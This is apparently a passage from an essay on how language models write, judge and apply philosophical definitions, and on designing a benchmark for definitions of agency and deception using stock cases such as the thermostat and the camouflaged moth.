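Over 50 rounds of the mixed games, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of accuracy rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped rising, while its ratings of conciseness fell from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%.

Accuracy ratings stayed flat, which suggests that the fall in valid counterexamples was not due to better definitions. Drucker and Mahowald also found that the longer definitions tended to become lists of special cases. Some repairs undid earlier ones. In Opus's games about "expert", the requirement that an expert understand principles was added or removed about four times in ten rounds.

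The finding about accuracy is weaker than the finding about length because only Opus rated the definitions for accuracy. A judge that accepts bad counterexamples may also find flaws in a sound definition, and so miss a real improvement. The experiment also had no human control group. Philosophers have improved their analyses over decades, but their definitions might also grow to 95 words if they had to complete 50 rounds in an afternoon.

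The prompts may also have limited the models' performance. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) responds to earlier tests that found models weak at moral reasoning. With better prompting and test conditions, models matched or exceeded experts at identifying and weighing morally relevant facts.

### Newer models as judges

Models have improved since Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, at least at the related task of judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning about questions that nobody can settle by experiment or proof. The main test has 560 short texts that each defend a position, and 1,461 expert-rated arguments against them. According to Epoch AI, a model's score on this test is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. Even an ideal judge would score only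 about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. In August 2026 the best model on the combined index, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024.

An example from an earlier version of the test shows how a model judge can go wrong. The position is that one can derive what ought to be from what is. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so the objection fails, and three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9, according to Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. The objection sounds like a standard one, and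 the model accepted it without much thought. (A better critic would attack the second premise, since calling a moral belief true is itself a moral claim.)

A newer model would therefore probably judge counterexamples better than Opus 4.5 did. It would not necessarily write better definitions, since those scores measure only how well models judge what others have written.

### Machines that apply definitions

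Scoring a definition also requires applying it to the cases, which Allen (2023) had GPT-4 do in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*. Given a definition and a short description of a thing, the model wrote an argument about whether the definition covered it, then answered yes or no. Allen tested three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman", each on 100 examples from the database Wikidata. GPT-4's answers agreed almost perfectly with the database, with kappas from 0.92 to 0.96. They differed in 18 of 600 cases, and Allen attributed 12 of those to errors in the database, such as a brown dwarf listed as a planet.

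The International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition, which requires a planet to orbit the Sun, scored best for "planet". Only eight known bodies meet that definition, yet GPT-4 accepted 49 of the 50 planets in the sample, so at least 41 of those don't meet it as written. GPT-4 must have read "the Sun" as "a star" or relied on what it already knew about planets. The high kappa is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could recognise a planet, but not that the definition is good.

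*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) also warns social scientists that a model given a vague definition may supply a plausible label without mentioning the ambiguity, whereas human experts would ask what the definition means. More recent models can follow an unusual definition well when they are given it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests models on questions about texts that give familiar words special meanings. Supplying the definitions raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on one set of questions from 70% to 97%.

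Models that can state a definition can't always apply it, at least if they are older models. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, but still misclassified about 28% of examples for the concepts they had defined correctly.

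Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a few questions usually show whether a person understands what a haiku is, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Models may misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, so a short test that works on people may not work on models. Similarly, the stock cases may catch the mistakes philosophers tend to make in defining agency but miss the ones machines make.

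Some machine-written definitions serve a practical purpose and don't need to be philosophically correct. In *Iterative Definition Refinement for Zero-Shot Classification via LLM-Based Semantic Prototype Optimization* (2026), models write definitions for categories of web page. A program then converts the definitions and pages into lists of numbers and puts each page in the category whose definition has the most similar list. A definition is good for this purpose if it helps the program sort pages well, even if it doesn't state any necessary or sufficient conditions.

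### A benchmark with eight cases

A benchmark for definitions of agency and deception could start with eight of the stock cases. Each proposal would contain one definition of agency, for the first five cases, and one of deception, for the other three:

| Case | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| Human | Agent |
| Falling stone | Not an agent |
| Rock that happens to block a pipe | Not an agent |
| Thermostat | Disputed |
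| Evolution | Disputed |
| Liar whom the listener believes | Deceives |
| Honestly mistaken speaker | Doesn't deceive |
| Camouflaged moth that birds usually miss | Disputed |

We can try it out on existing definitions. For agency, we can use the bare requirement that a system's behaviour be optimal for some goal, the cybernetic requirement that a system sense and reduce the gap between its state and a target, and the definitions by Orseau and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Adlam and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues' definition appears twice because whether the thermostat counts as an agent under it depends on whether the system includes whatever created the thermostat.

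| Definition of agency | Human | Stone | Rock in pipe | Thermostat | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for some goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orseau and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cybernetic feedback | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Kenton and colleagues, system alone | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, with its creator | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
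| Adlam and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No |

A short calculation gives Orseau and colleagues' verdict on the thermostat. Suppose a device can respond only to the current reading, and the possible goals are to keep the room at 20°, keep it away from 20°, make it as hot as possible and make it as cold as possible. After five cold readings and five warm ones, with the usual response to each, M_d is 1/6 × 1/6 ≈ 0.028 and M_g is about 0.046. P(agent) is then 0.62, and it rises to 0.93 after a hundred readings. The figures are the same for an animal population whose coats thicken in cold periods and thin in warm ones.

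The number of correct verdicts, out of five, depends on how the benchmark's designer labels the thermostat and evolution:

| Definition of agency | Neither is an agent | Only evolution is | Only the thermostat is | Both are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for some goal | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Orseau and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Cybernetic feedback | 4 | 3 | **5** | 4 |
| Kenton and colleagues, system alone | 4 | **5** | 3 | 4 |
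| Kenton and colleagues, with its creator | 3 | 4 | 4 | **5** |
| Adlam and colleagues | **5** | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Each way of labelling the two disputed cases makes a different definition score best, so the designer effectively chooses the winner by choosing the labels. The scoring also produces some absurd ties. For example, if both disputed cases are labelled as agents, Adlam and colleagues' definition scores no better than one that counts every stone as an agent.

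The deception cases have the same problem:

| Definition of deception | Liar | Mistaken speaker | Moth | Score if the moth deceives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a false belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Traditional | Yes | No | No | 2 | 3 |
| Sahbane and colleagues, moth alone | Yes | No | No | 2 | 3 |
| Skyrms | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Artiga and Paternotte, 2017 | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |

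If the moth deceives, the traditional definition ties with one that counts every honest mistake as deception. The three cases also don't distinguish the traditional definition from the causal one, or Skyrms's account from Artiga and Paternotte's, although the two in each pair differ a great deal on other examples.

It is better to score only the clear cases and publish each definition's verdicts on the disputed ones beside its score, so that readers can see what kind of agency or deception it describes. Averaging over the possible labels doesn't help, because each disputed case then adds half a point to every definition, which is the same as leaving it out.

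### How many proposals would pass by luck

Leaving out the disputed cases makes the test easier to pass. If a proposal's verdicts were no better than coin flips, its chance of getting all eight cases right would be 1/2⁸, or about 4 in 1,000. With only the five clear cases, the chance would be about 31 in 1,000. A definition of agency alone would be tested on only three clear cases, and its chance would be 125 in 1,000.

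With ten clear cases, about one proposal in 1,000 would pass by luck, and with twenty, about one in a million. These figures assume that each verdict is random, which isn't true of real proposals. If each verdict on a clear case has a 90% chance of being right, about 590 proposals in 1,000 will pass a test of five cases, and about 122 will pass a test of twenty.

Thoughtless definitions can also pass the test. "An agent is a living thing" classifies the human, the stone and the rock correctly. Adding a brick and a bottle cap wouldn't reveal the flaw, because any definition that excludes lifeless objects excludes those too.

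Pairs of cases that differ only in the relevant respect would be more useful. For example, one skier steers down a slope to a hut, and another, unconscious after a fall, slides down the same slope to the same hut. Both are alive, but only the first is acting as an agent. The liar and the mistaken speaker are already such a pair. If a definition earns a point only for classifying both cases in a pair correctly, one that relies on an irrelevant feature will classify both the same way and earn nothing.

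### Famous cases and lists of exceptions

If a model was trained on the literature, the thermostat example appeared many times in its training data. The model can write a definition that fits the famous examples but may fail on new ones, just as Shoham's preference for late abnormality handled the original shooting problem but failed on a variation. Drucker and Mahowald suspect that models do well on "to lie" and "to know" partly because philosophers have written so much about lying and knowing.

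The obvious remedy is to write new cases and keep them secret. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their literary examples from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, and the main dataset for the Conceptual Reasoning Index is available only on request. To test definitions of agency, a fallen branch that happens to hold a gate shut could replace the rock in the pipe, and a float that closes a valve when a water tank is full could replace the thermostat.

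New cases have no agreed verdicts, however, so somebody has to show them to people and keep only those on which nearly everyone agrees. Five raters aren't really enough. If opinion on a case is split 60 to 40, five randomly chosen people will still all agree about 9% of the time, so some disputed cases will look clear. With ten people, this happens only 0.6% of the time.

A definition can also pass the test cases by listing exceptions, as in "An agent is anything whose behaviour suits some goal, except stones, and rocks in pipes." Drucker and Mahowald's models drifted towards such lists despite instructions not to write them. A benchmark could subtract points for length, much as Orseau and colleagues give complicated explanations less weight.

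With only eight cases, though, any strict penalty on length would reject every definition. Eight yes-or-no verdicts take eight bits to write down. English carries about one bit per letter by the usual estimate, so an 11-word definition takes about 60 bits, and it would need about 60 cases before it was shorter than a plain list of the verdicts. A 95-word definition would need more than 500.

A definition can also hide its length in technical terms. "An agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently" has only 17 words because "policy" and "change" are defined elsewhere. A fair count would include those definitions, but it would penalise exact definitions more than vague ones. Secret cases deal with exceptions better than a length penalty does, because a proposer can't write exceptions for cases it hasn't seen.

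### Putting the frame in the question

The two rows for Kenton and colleagues' definition show what happens if a benchmark asks only "Is a thermostat an agent?" A proposer could choose whichever system gives the verdict it wants. The question should state where the system ends and give the facts that a definition might need:

| What the question states | Who needs it |
|---|---|
| What the system did | Orseau and colleagues |
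| What it would do if its actions had other effects | Kenton and colleagues, Sahbane and colleagues |
| How it works inside | Adlam and colleagues, Babcock and McShea |
| How its behaviour or appearance came about | Artiga and Paternotte |
| How often a signal occurs in each situation | Skyrms |

For the thermostat, the question might read: "The system is the switch on the wall, excluding the heater and the designers. A metal strip closes it below 20° and opens it above 20°. It would follow the same rule if someone replaced the heater with a cooler." For the moth, the question must include how often birds miss it, because Skyrms's verdict depends on that.

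Expert judges also struggle when details are missing. When Cooper and colleagues compared their ratings for the 2025 dataset, different readings of the texts were among the most common causes of large disagreements. They concluded that arguments are easier to judge when the text gives more context.

The extra detail gives the proposer hints. If a question describes what a thermostat would do with a cooler, the proposer can infer that this matters. The proposer should therefore submit its definition before seeing the questions, and someone else should apply it.

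### Who does the marking

In the games that Opus 4.5 played alone, it wrote the counterexamples, repaired the definitions and judged both, so any misunderstanding of a concept could affect all three jobs. Human raters avoid this problem, and they should agree more when judging a written definition against a fully described case than when judging whether a counterexample is good.

Discussion among raters would help too. For the 2025 dataset, four to six experts independently rated 52 arguments, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. They had agreed to change a rating only for a reason, not because others disagreed. Afterwards, all but three of the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Drucker and Mahowald's raters never discussed their ratings, which may partly explain the low kappas in that experiment.

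Human raters may also raise their standards when they know that a machine is the author. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study that followed 16 philosophers for three years. As they came to recognise what AI systems could do, they narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. Hiding who wrote a proposal is sensible, but Cooper and colleagues found that raters could often tell anyway. Having someone rewrite every proposal in the same plain style would help.

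Style can mislead machine judges as well. In the 2025 dataset, the long arguments written by the researchers were almost always strong, while those written by models were disproportionately weak, so a judge could do well just by recognising which were which. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that extra training improved a model mainly at spotting poor arguments, many of them written by models. The improvement remained when the researchers rewrote the arguments, so it did not come from recognising style alone.

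Cooper and colleagues' human raters took five to fifteen minutes to mark a short item. At ten minutes per verdict, marking 1,000 proposals on eight cases each would take more than 1,300 hours. A model could instead apply every proposal to the five clear cases, and people could then check those that pass on all eight. About 31 proposals would pass by luck, and checking them would take about 41 hours. Checking the proposals that passed on merit would add to that time.

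Such a filter would also reject some good definitions. In Allen's work, GPT-4 disagreed with the database on 3% of examples. If a model misapplied a correct definition that often, about 14% of correct definitions would fail at least one of five cases. Running the model several times, or having people check a sample of the rejects, would reduce the loss.

### What a score leaves out

A definition can get a perfect score without being useful. "An agent is a living thing" passes the clear cases of agency, but it excludes every AI system, whatever the system does, so it can't be used to find AI systems that pursue dangerous goals. Kenton and colleagues' definition gets the same score on those cases and also comes with a procedure for finding a system's goals.

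The score also omits theorems. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect, and their proof covers even systems that nobody has thought to put in a benchmark. Machines might be good at producing such results. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that investigates philosophical questions, records the support for each conclusion and the objections to it, and uses the proof checker Lean on arguments in formal language. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition of agency but not that the definition is about agency, so the clear cases are still useful for checking that.

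The eight questions also supply all the facts the proposed definition needs, so they don't test whether anyone could obtain those facts. Artiga and Paternotte's definition requires knowing the history of a trait, which biologists can often only infer. Adlam and colleagues' definition requires knowing whether a system compares possible actions using a model of the world, which is hard to determine from the billions of numbers inside a neural network. To test measurability, one could give two research teams the same trained system and definition and see whether they reach the same verdict.

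Researchers could also test whether a definition helps them make predictions. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, for instance, distinguished two CoinRun programs that behaved differently when the coin moved. A benchmark could include a few such trained systems and award points for correctly predicting what each will do after a change. The definition "an agent is a living thing" would earn no points, because it does not distinguish the two programs.
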